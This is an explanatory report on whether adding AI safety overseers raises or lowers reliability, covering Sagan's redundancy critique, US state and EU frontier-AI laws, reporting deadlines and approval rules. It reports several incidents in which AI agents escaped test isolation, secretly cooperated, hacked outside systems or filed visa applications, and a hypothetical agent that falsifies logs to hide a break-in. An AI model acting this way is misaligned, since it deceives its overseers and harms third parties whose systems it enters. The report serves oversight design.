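# How redundant safety organizations can lower reliability through shirking and added complexity

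## Why adding a second safety body can fail to add safety

Governments and companies usually have more than one body check dangerous technology. A nuclear plant has its own safety staff and a national regulator. An AI developer may have an internal review team, an outside evaluator, an auditor and, in some places, a regulator. In this report, an overseer is any body or agent that checks a system for danger. When more than one overseer could catch the same failure, engineers call this redundancy, and they value it because a second check may catch what the first one missed.

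The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear weapons, has argued that an extra safety body may add much less protection than people expect, and in some conditions may leave everyone less safe. His argument is easiest to follow by starting with the arithmetic he disputes.

### The multiplication rule

Suppose an overseer misses 1 in every 10 dangerous systems it reviews. If a second overseer reviews everything the first one passed and catches nine-tenths of the remaining dangerous systems, only 1 in 100 gets past both. With a third overseer, 1 in 1,000 gets through, and in general *n* overseers who each miss a fraction *m* let through a fraction *m* to the power *n*. Jonathan Bendor used the same numbers for a car with duplicate brake circuits in *Parallel Systems*, his book on redundancy in government. The passage appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the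 Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

Engineers apply the rule to far smaller numbers. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators reason about reliability, gives the example of a part that fails with probability 0.0001 over some period. The rule gives a probability of 0.00000001 that two such parts both fail. Much of the rule's appeal is that no laboratory could run tests long enough to confirm a figure like that. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and multiplication lets a manufacturer argue that its parts meet that standard.

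The rule holds only under certain assumptions. The best known is independence, which means that one overseer's miss doesn't make another's more likely. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. A 747 can fly on one engine, and the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that, as Downer recounts, it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The multiplication was correct, but it assumed that the engines would fail independently, and all four were taking in the same ash-filled air.

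The arithmetic also holds only if each overseer can do the whole job alone. An auditor who reads a company's paperwork isn't a backup for an evaluator who tests its models, because the auditor can't catch what the tests would find. Someone must also act on a single warning; if a system can go ahead with one approval out of two, the result is quite different. And adding the second overseer must change nothing else, so the first must work as hard as before and the people under inspection must take the same risks. The arithmetic counts only the unsafe systems that overseers miss, not the safe systems they wrongly block.

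### From vacuum tubes to government offices

The idea of getting reliability out of bad parts comes from early computing. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, asked how a machine full of faulty components could still give right answers. His basic method was to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept whatever the majority produced. If each machine errs independently with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For machines that err 1 time in 10, that is 2.8 times in 100. (It is a weaker result than the 1 in 1,000 above because a majority needs two machines to be right, while an alarm needs only one.)

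But whatever counts the votes can fail too. If it errs with probability ε, the total error becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). Von Neumann showed that once ε reaches one-sixth, each further round of voting makes the output worse, until it is no better than a coin toss. So the founding work on redundancy already included a condition under which more checking does harm. Von Neumann also assumed for simplicity that malfunctions are independent, but wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let them depend on one another.

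The political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought public agencies needed the same kind of slack, but reformers at the time saw two offices with overlapping duties as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives as the clearest example the budgeting system that Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon, whose ideal was no duplication between organizations at all. Landau argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors.

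Landau later put this more strongly in *The arrogance of optimism*, where he and Chisholm (1988) called efficiency the most pernicious doctrine ever imposed on public administration. They cite Chrysler, which eliminated its stocks of spare parts. Soon afterwards, a strike elsewhere cut off supplies and left 21,000 workers idle at plants that were not on strike. Landau and Chisholm did not want duplication everywhere, but they wanted managers to find the points where a single failure could bring down a whole programme and put backups there.

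Landau and the efficiency reformers disagreed about whether a duplicate office was worth its cost. Neither side worried much that duplication could make the work less reliable.

### Sagan's objection

That worry came from the study of accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Their parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways, which he called interactive complexity. They also have so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can step in, which he called tight coupling. A safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest in these ways. Downer reports that Perrow suggested the Space Shuttle's many backups made its workings unpredictable even to its designers.

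Sagan applied this to the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His findings included false indications from safety devices and backup systems in the missile-warning network, some of which nearly set off a nuclear war. He attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the book's closing lines, where that phrase appears.

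The best-known version of this argument came after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards might produce less security and described three ways this could happen. The first is common-mode failure, in which a single fault defeats all the redundant parts at once. Every added part is another place where such a fault can start, as when a guard secretly works for the attackers. The second is shirking, in which people or agencies put in less effort because they know others are also checking. The third is overcompensation, in which operators take greater risks because an added safeguard makes the system seem safer.

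Complexity, Perrow's concern, is a fourth reason a second safety body can fail to add safety. Extra parts need something to manage them. An airliner with a spare engine also needs a device that detects when an engine has failed, cuts its fuel and adjusts the rudder. As Downer points out, that device must be at least as dependable as the most critical thing it manages, and the makers cannot simply duplicate it, because the duplicates would also need a manager. Similarly, when two overseers disagree about whether an AI system is safe, someone has to decide between them, and there may be only one person or body to do so.

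Sagan thought engineers had neglected shirking because of a "translation problem." Unlike agencies, machines are unaware of each other's existence. He also wrote, in an extract that Farnam Street reprints, that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact."

### Less help, no help, and harm

Most of the evidence cited against redundancy supports only the claim that a second overseer helped less than expected. That is easily confused with the stronger claim that the second overseer made things worse.

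In the earlier example, two overseers each miss 1 danger in 10. If the second also misses half of what the first missed, 1 danger in 20 gets through. That is five times as many as the rule predicts, but half as many as with a single overseer. Similarly, according to Downer, experiments tend to show that backup systems of different design do better than identical copies but worse than truly independent parts would. If the second overseer misses everything the first missed, 1 danger in 10 still gets through, and the money spent on the second body adds no safety.

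A second overseer that only misses dangers leaves total reliability where it was, even if it shares all of the first overseer's blind spots. For the addition to backfire and lower total reliability, the second overseer has to do some damage, such as making the first careless, introducing faults of its own, or tempting developers into bigger risks. Shirking alone must be fairly severe to cause this. If the two overseers' errors stay independent, each must go from missing 1 danger in 10 to missing almost 1 in 3 before the pair lets through more than the single overseer did.

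Downer adapts an example from Sagan to show how redundancy can do damage. In it, an aircraft can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. Engines fail independently. The plane is lost if any engine explodes or if all of them stop, so with *n* engines the risk is 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ. Downer compares two engines with four, and the formula also covers one and three.

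| Engines | Risk by the multiplication rule | Risk once explosions count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% |

The second engine helps a great deal, though much less than the rule implies. The third does slight harm, and the fourth does more. If explosions made up a little under 8% of failures instead of 10%, the third engine would make no difference. So adding the same piece of equipment can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on how many it already has. Boeing used this kind of reasoning, with real figures, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more.

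A failure that gets past many reviewers doesn't show whether the extra reviewers helped or hurt. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of it. He suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers, and that fewer would have been more likely to find it. He may be right, but the crash would look the same if the reviewers had all worked hard from the same mistaken drawing, or if they had caught dozens of other faults that a smaller group would have missed.

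Sagan claimed less than people sometimes credit him with. Matthew Bunn's reply in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), notes that Sagan "provides a warning" but never recommends against larger guard forces. Bunn accepted Sagan's mechanisms and added others. Plants in a hurry to expand guard coverage may skimp on background checks and training, or work their existing guards longer until they are exhausted.

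He also gave reasons why adding guards might help more than expected. A single traitor would be disastrous in a force of five guards facing three attackers, but probably not in a force of twenty. Some guards at American plants had told interviewers that they would run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. His main complaint was the lack of public data on how strong these effects were. He also showed that the collapse in Sagan's figures disappears under a milder assumption about shirking.

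*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) also argued that an earlier article in the journal had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. According to *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), that article was Sagan's. Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a guard force to test the three mechanisms. In the simulation, common-mode failure did make security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode failure. These results depend on the model's assumptions. For instance, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the capacity to vet guards stayed fixed as their number rose, so infiltrators could get in more and more easily. The simulation shows that a backfire can happen, but measurement is needed to find out how often real organizations meet those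 conditions.

### The question for a new AI overseer

When someone proposes another regulator, evaluator or auditor for AI, the decision-maker has to ask whether fewer dangerous systems would get through with the new body than without it, once everyone has adjusted to it. The hard part is accounting for that adjustment.

A decision-maker considering a second safety body first needs to map who already checks what, because a body that looks for a different danger isn't redundant and the multiplication rule doesn't apply to it. The next step is to establish whether one refusal can stop a system or one approval can release it. The decision-maker then needs the detection rates the overseers would have after the new body arrives, including any drop in effort. It also helps to look for errors that all the overseers would make together, accidents that the extra layer could cause, and signs that developers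 would take greater risks because of it. The calculation comes last because each number in it comes from one of these earlier answers.

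## Mapping who checks what: gaps, conflicts and duplicate demands among AI rules

A map of oversight should list five things for each overseer: the failure it looks for, the evidence it sees, the event that starts its review, its deadline, and what it can stop. If two overseers look for different failures, they have divided the work, and losing either one leaves its failure unchecked.

Counting the bodies that check an AI developer is misleading. In December 2026 a large American developer could name about ten outside bodies with some part in checking its models: offices in three states, two federal bodies, the EU, the UK, a hired auditor and at least two private evaluators. Some can't demand anything from the developer yet, and others never will be able to. Several depend on the same report from the developer.

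### Laws, promises and bills

Three American states have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but only California's SB 53 was in force in December 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

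New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The act gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which developers will fund through fees. Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits. From January 2028, developers above the same revenue threshold must hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

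The EU's AI Act, also in force, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A code of practice explains how a developer can meet them, but signing it is optional.

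The White House accord is not legally binding. Six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to a board review is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" hold it by January 31, 2027, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

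Government testing in the United States and Britain is voluntary too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order in June added a 30-day window in which security agencies can look at a model early. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models with the developers' cooperation, as do private evaluators such as METR, which studies how well AI agents act on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour.

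Bills make up the remaining group. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal proposals for outside assessment, and none of the federal bills on frontier AI had become law by early December. Some measures that did pass only prepare for outside assessment, so a map should not list them as working safeguards. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes a California registry of AI auditors and a Virginia law that requires a legislative commission to recommend how to license them.

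### What each overseer can see

| Overseer | Looks for | Evidence it sees | What starts a review | Deadline | What it can stop or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents; risks from internal use | Developers' reports and summaries; reports from the public | A report arrives | 15 days for incidents | Cannot stop a model; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
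| New York financial services office (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | Developers' reports and disclosure statements | A report or statement arrives | 72 hours for incidents | Writes rules; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois emergency agency and attorney general (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents; breaches of the act | Developers' reports; audit reports from 2028 | A report arrives | 72 hours for incidents | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
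| EU AI Office | Systemic risks; serious incidents | Developers' documents; the model itself, if it chooses to test | A report, or the office's own decision | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Can restrict or withdraw a model; fines |
| Accord's external auditors | Safety controls that don't work | What the company shows them | The company hires them | None for finishing | Nothing; they report to a board committee |
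| CAISI and the UK institute | Dangerous capabilities; security weaknesses | The model, before or after release | Agreement with the developer | By agreement | Nothing |
| METR and Apollo Research | Dangerous autonomy; deception | The access a developer grants | Agreement with the developer | By agreement | Nothing |

The three state offices look for the same failure under very similar definitions, but they are less redundant than they appear because all three learn of an incident mainly from the developer. If the company's engineers never notice it, or its lawyers decide it doesn't qualify, all three offices miss it. Having three offices makes it more likely that at least one will understand a report, but hardly more likely that any of them will receive one.

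SB 53 has two reporting routes that don't depend on the developer's own judgment. Members of the public can report an incident, and the law protects employees responsible for assessing catastrophic risk if they take concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. These routes matter more for redundancy than a second state's filing deadline because they can catch a failure that the company hides. However, under the text in AGORA, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

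The testers, CAISI, the UK institute and the private evaluators, form a separate group. Each can discover a dangerous ability that a model's developer overlooked, so they can back one another up. An Illinois auditor can't stand in for them, because the audit checks compliance with the law. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain any deviation.

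The auditors under the White House accord come closer to overlapping with the Illinois audit. They have to assess whether a company's controls work, and a developer that breaks its own published framework will often have a control that doesn't. From 2028, a company could hire one firm for both jobs, which would save money, but the map would then list the same overseer twice.

### One incident and its deadlines

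The following case is hypothetical. At 9 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, engineers at a large developer find signs that one of its released models, which the company uses internally as a coding agent, has been falsifying its activity logs. The false logs hid the model's break-in to another firm's server. Nobody is hurt. At 9 a.m. on January 11, the company's investigators confirm what happened. The developer sells its models in all three states and in Europe, and it has signed both the White House accord and the EU code.

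Its lawyers first have to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident." SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
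- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply here, and only if the company judges that the falsified logs show a "materially increased" risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely follows the definitions in California and New York, so suppose the company decides that the logs do show such a risk under all three states' laws.

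| Who must hear | Under which definition | Time limit | Latest date in this case | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal task force | "Rogue behavior" | At once; no set number of hours | January 4 | The task force can press the company to fix the problem |
| New York financial services office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | January 7, 9 a.m. | The office, and the attorney general through the courts |
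| Illinois emergency agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | January 7, 9 a.m. | The attorney general, through the courts |
| EU AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach, under the code | 5 days from becoming aware | January 9 | The AI Office can demand information and order changes |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | January 19 or 26 | The office can pass the report on; the attorney general can sue over a missing one |
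| The company's auditor and board committee | Controls that failed | None | None | The committee oversees the repair |

California has two possible deadlines because its law counts from when a developer discovers an incident but doesn't define discovery. The report is due on January 19 if the first signs count, or on January 26 if the company can wait for confirmation. The later date is 19 days after New York's deadline. The gap between the states therefore depends on the wording of the trigger as well as the number of hours allowed. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the New York act's reasonable-belief test as one of its improvements on California's law.

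If the server belonged to a hospital and lives were at risk, California would require a warning within 24 hours. The warning would go to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services.

The EU row depends on the code of practice. The AI Act itself defines a serious incident as one that causes harm, such as a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property, so a break-in that caused no harm might not qualify. A developer that hadn't signed the code could then argue that it didn't have to report the break-in to the AI Office.

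### Seams

A seam is a gap between two overseers' remits where each may assume the other is responsible. Incidents from 2026 show where some of these seams are.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) recounts that the agents were supposed to stay isolated but found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 was in force, but it isn't clear that the law's definition covers what most readers would call a serious safety incident. Nobody was killed or injured, so the case would have to rest on deception. The law excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion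 may not apply, because a cyber test isn't designed to elicit deception of the developer, but someone would still have to show that the agents' secret cooperation counted as deception and raised the risk of catastrophe.

According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four similar cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. The rule that exempts tests has a good purpose, since a developer shouldn't have to report itself for provoking bad behaviour in the lab, but many of these incidents have happened during testing.

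In October, after one of Anthropic's test models submitted visa applications, the federal task force told companies to report and fix "rogue behavior" (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). This request was broader than California's law. Submitting a visa application falls far short of the state's definition, so in this case the voluntary federal channel covered something that the binding state law didn't. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but no new laws or rules were discussed at their first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that ignored the request would be more likely to anger the administration than to be fined.

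SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" in two different ways. The chapter on incident reports counts the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury, while the chapter on whistleblowers also counts thefts that damage property. Someone on the security team who had read the whistleblower chapter could reasonably think that a theft that damaged property but hurt no one was reportable, while the legal team, reading the chapter on incident reports, thought it wasn't.

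The rules also leave a gap for models that a company uses but hasn't released. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model, but it doesn't count purely internal use as deployment. CAISI's agreements concern testing before release, which can come months after a company's own staff start working with a model. In the meantime, California gets a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Narayan argues that some of the most consequential risks may appear at this stage, since companies often run their more advanced models internally and sometimes give them fewer safeguards.

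A gap can also appear after everyone has been told of an incident. In the invented case, up to six bodies learn of the break-in, and each may assume that another is making sure the model is safe to run. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and, from January 2027, to publish an anonymised annual summary, but it doesn't require the office to investigate or to check the repair. The accord does require a committee of the company's own board to see that the company fixes problems.

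### Requirements that pull against each other

Two rules conflict when a company can obey one only by breaking the other. The different deadlines don't conflict, because a developer that reports to everyone within 72 hours also meets California's limit. Early reports may contain mistakes, but California lets developers amend them when they learn more.

Secrecy is more likely to cause a real conflict. Suppose a developer sells a model to a defence agency under a contract that forbids it to discuss failures, and the model then causes a critical safety incident. The developer would have to break the contract to report the incident as state law requires. SB 53 avoids this problem because it doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. But this means that California officials could hear nothing about an incident involving some of the most sensitive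 uses of AI.

The states also differ in how much they disclose. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. New York's sponsors say that their act expands access to such reports, and Illinois developers must publish a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days of receiving it. A company could write more frankly to a regulator it trusts to keep a report confidential than to the others. The regulators would then hold reports on the same event with different amounts of detail.

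Rules about auditors could also conflict. The California registry law, as Transparency Coalition describes it, prohibits anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. A San Francisco developer could therefore choose a firm that satisfies Illinois but isn't allowed to work in California. Registration would solve the problem if the registry is ready and accepts the firm before the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

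### Duplicate paperwork and the people who do it

From January 2027, a large developer will have to publish a safety framework under each of three state laws and send both California and Illinois regular summaries of the risks from internal use. New York also requires the developer to provide a disclosure statement about the company and its ownership and to pay a share of the office's running costs, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. Illinois will later require yearly audits, in addition to the work of the accord's auditor.

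Some of this duplication adds very little work. SB 53 requires an incident report to contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The New York requirements listed by IRMI are the same four items in the same words, so a company can fill in one form and send it to both states.

Deciding what the form should say takes the most work. A lawyer can't judge alone whether a model's deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone who understands the model has to look at the evidence, and the people who can do that would often otherwise be testing the next model. If the laws share a definition, they need to make the judgment only once. If each overseer sets its own test or sends its own follow-up questions, the same few people have to respond to every overseer.

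A new overseer's demands could make AI less safe as well as waste money. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer's testers catch 9 dangers in 10, but meeting those demands takes so much of their time that they catch only 8 in 10. Twice as many dangers now get past them. If the overseer only reads what the developer sends, and so finds nothing the testers missed, all of those dangers go uncaught. The overseer would have to catch half of them to restore the original level of safety.

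This can happen even with competent regulators if experts are scarce, and there is some sign that they are. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. The report's list of contributors also suggests that the field is small. One of its 13 writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. The same people could plausibly write a company's report, review it for the state, or advise on what it should contain.

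In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman added to Sagan's list the Dedicated Worker problem, in which people bypass burdensome safeguards to get their work done. They use a waste basket to prop open a locked door that slows them down, and they write down long, frequently changed passwords and keep them somewhere handy. Norman argued that the people who defeat safeguards are those who care most about finishing the work, not the lazy ones, because an accident is unlikely on any given day but the deadline is certain. He thought training would help only a little, because security professionals do the same thing.

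He offered this from experience and everyday examples, without measuring how often it happens. Still, AI rules leave room for it. SB 53 lets each large developer set out in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require a new public report. A team that is late with a release has a reason to call its changes minor. Companies can also protect themselves in advance by writing vague frameworks, since a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. Neither example shows that any developer has done this, but both suggest where to look for it.

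### One standard or several

The White House and much of the industry want fewer sets of rules. CGTN (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and wants to remove obstacles created by state legislatures. The better argument for a single standard is that it could improve safety. If it spared companies from preparing three frameworks and answering three sets of questions, the same experts could do more testing. A national regulator could also pay for a technical staff that no single state could afford, and companies would know whom to call when something went wrong.

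People disagree about how divided the rules are now. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* quotes Hochul as saying that New York's law created "a unified benchmark" with California's, while the Wiley note calls the final version "another unique state standard." Both are partly right, because the laws largely share definitions and forms but differ in their deadlines, triggers and recipients. Illinois has also overridden local AI regulation, and SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so developers do not face a different frontier law in every city.

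Supporters of overlapping rules point to how often federal policy changes. Trump scrapped his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that his administration then replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI and renegotiated the testing agreements. By September 2026 the president was praising an accord whose signatories would, in his view, police themselves. If Congress had allowed only federal oversight, each of these changes would have applied to the whole country. Instead, state laws stayed in place and state bills continued through their legislatures as federal policy changed.

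Having several overseers also makes capture harder, where an overseer comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. A company that has won over one regulator still has to deal with the others, and an office that approves a weak report may look foolish if another state asks hard questions about it. This protection is weaker when the overseers are less independent of each other. If they all hire from the same small group of experts and copy the same definitions, a company may not need to persuade each of them separately.

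Harmonising the rules saves companies work, but it also repeats the shared template's gaps. If California's definition fails to cover a break-in during a test, and New York and Illinois use the same words, their laws won't cover it either. The federal request about rogue behaviour covered the visa case because it used a different, looser test. Overlap is useful for a given failure when the overseers see different evidence or apply different definitions, but this kind of overlap also costs companies more. A reasonable compromise is to standardise forms and deadlines, where differences rarely help catch failures, and leave room for differences in testing.

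### Repairs

A lead agency would most directly address the gaps between agencies. When a report arrives, one office would be responsible for finding out whether the developer had fixed the problem, and everyone else would know which office it was. The federal task force could take on this role, since one of its leaders, Emil Michael, is building a system to give the government early warnings of breaches and other problems. But if the lead agency misjudges a report, the other agencies may have stopped looking, so the arrangement works best if they keep the right to ask their own questions.

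Shared reporting channels would let each regulator keep its own powers. SB 53 already allows, but doesn't require, California to send incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would need no new legislation. In the invented case, California could then see New York's report on January 7 instead of waiting until the 19th or the 26th. Sharing would make the regulators faster and less likely to miss a detail, but it wouldn't give them a new source of evidence, because they would all still be reading the developer's account. A common store of sensitive reports would also be an attractive target for thieves.

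An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy one set of rules by obeying another, and California's SB 53 has one for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with California's, and breaking the federal standard becomes a violation of California law. The federal standard doesn't have to require that the report go to California. The clause could therefore remove a duplicate filing but also leave California without the report, unless the state arranged for the federal government to pass it on.

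The clause covers only federal documents, so complying with New York's stricter 72-hour rule can't satisfy California's requirement. It also covers only incident reporting, not the duty to publish a safety framework. Mutual recognition between states would go further. California could accept a report made under New York's law, and New York could accept a framework written for California. The states' shared template should make that fairly easy to arrange.

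In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would create a single entry point for the incident reports that several data protection and cybersecurity laws require. A company would file once, and the system, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, would send the report to each authority entitled to it. The package would also make the AI Office, rather than separate national authorities, the sole supervisor of many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The entry point would cut paperwork, but the same authorities would still receive the reports. The second change would reduce the number of overseers, so its effect on safety depends on how many failures the national authorities would have caught that the AI Office would miss.

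## Choosing whether one approval is enough or every overseer must agree

A map of oversight shows which bodies look for the same failure, but not what happens when they disagree. If three overseers review a model and two approve it, the decision rule determines whether the company can release it. Until someone sets that rule, we can infer very little about safety from the number of overseers.

Under conjunctive approval, a system may proceed only if every overseer approves, so any one of them can block it. Under disjunctive approval, one approval is enough, so the system is blocked only if every overseer refuses. Majority rule lies between the two.

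### Two kinds of error

An overseer's detection rate, *d*, is the probability that it catches a dangerous system it reviews. Its false-block rate, *f*, is the probability that it rejects a safe one. Suppose *k* overseers have the same rates and err independently.

With conjunctive approval, a dangerous system must get past every overseer, which happens with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ. This is the multiplication rule again, so anyone who uses that rule assumes that each overseer has a veto. A safe system must also get past every overseer, and at least one blocks it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

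With disjunctive approval, the overseers stop a dangerous system only if they all catch it, so it gets through with probability 1 − *d*ᵏ. They block a safe system only if they all wrongly reject it, which has probability *f*ᵏ. Under a two-out-of-three rule, a dangerous system gets through if exactly two or all three overseers miss it, which has probability 3*d*(1 − *d*)² + (1 − *d*)³.

The table uses overseers who catch 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones.

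| Overseers and rule | Dangerous systems that get through | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 20% | 10% |
| Three, all must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three, two must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three, one must approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Five, all must approve | 0.03% | 41.0% |
| Five, three must approve | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Five, one must approve | 67.2% | 0.001% |

When one approval is enough, going from one overseer to three more than doubles the share of dangerous systems that get through. Adding overseers backfires here even without Sagan's mechanisms, in which people relax, take bigger risks or share a blind spot.

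Vetoes have the opposite trouble. By the seventh overseer, conjunctive approval blocks more than half of all safe systems. Majority rule reduces both errors as the group grows, but it lets through far more dangerous systems than a veto does. (If the overseers all make exactly the same mistakes, every rule gives the same result as a single overseer.)

### Which mistake costs more

Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. If two of three overseers must approve a system, they let through about one dangerous system and block 28 safe ones. If all three must approve, they let through almost no dangerous systems but block 268 safe ones. The stricter rule therefore stops roughly one more dangerous system and blocks 240 more safe ones, which is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous system is more than about 250 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

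That might well be true of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but probably not of one that sometimes gives bad cooking advice. The threshold also depends on how common dangerous systems are. If 100 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, the threshold would fall to about 23. In the original example, requiring only one approval would be the best of the three rules only if a dangerous release were less than about seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

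Economists studied the same trade-off in how companies choose investments. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising these decisions when people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at one level and then at the next. In what they called a polyarchy, separate decision-makers can each accept a project, so the second may accept one that the first rejected.

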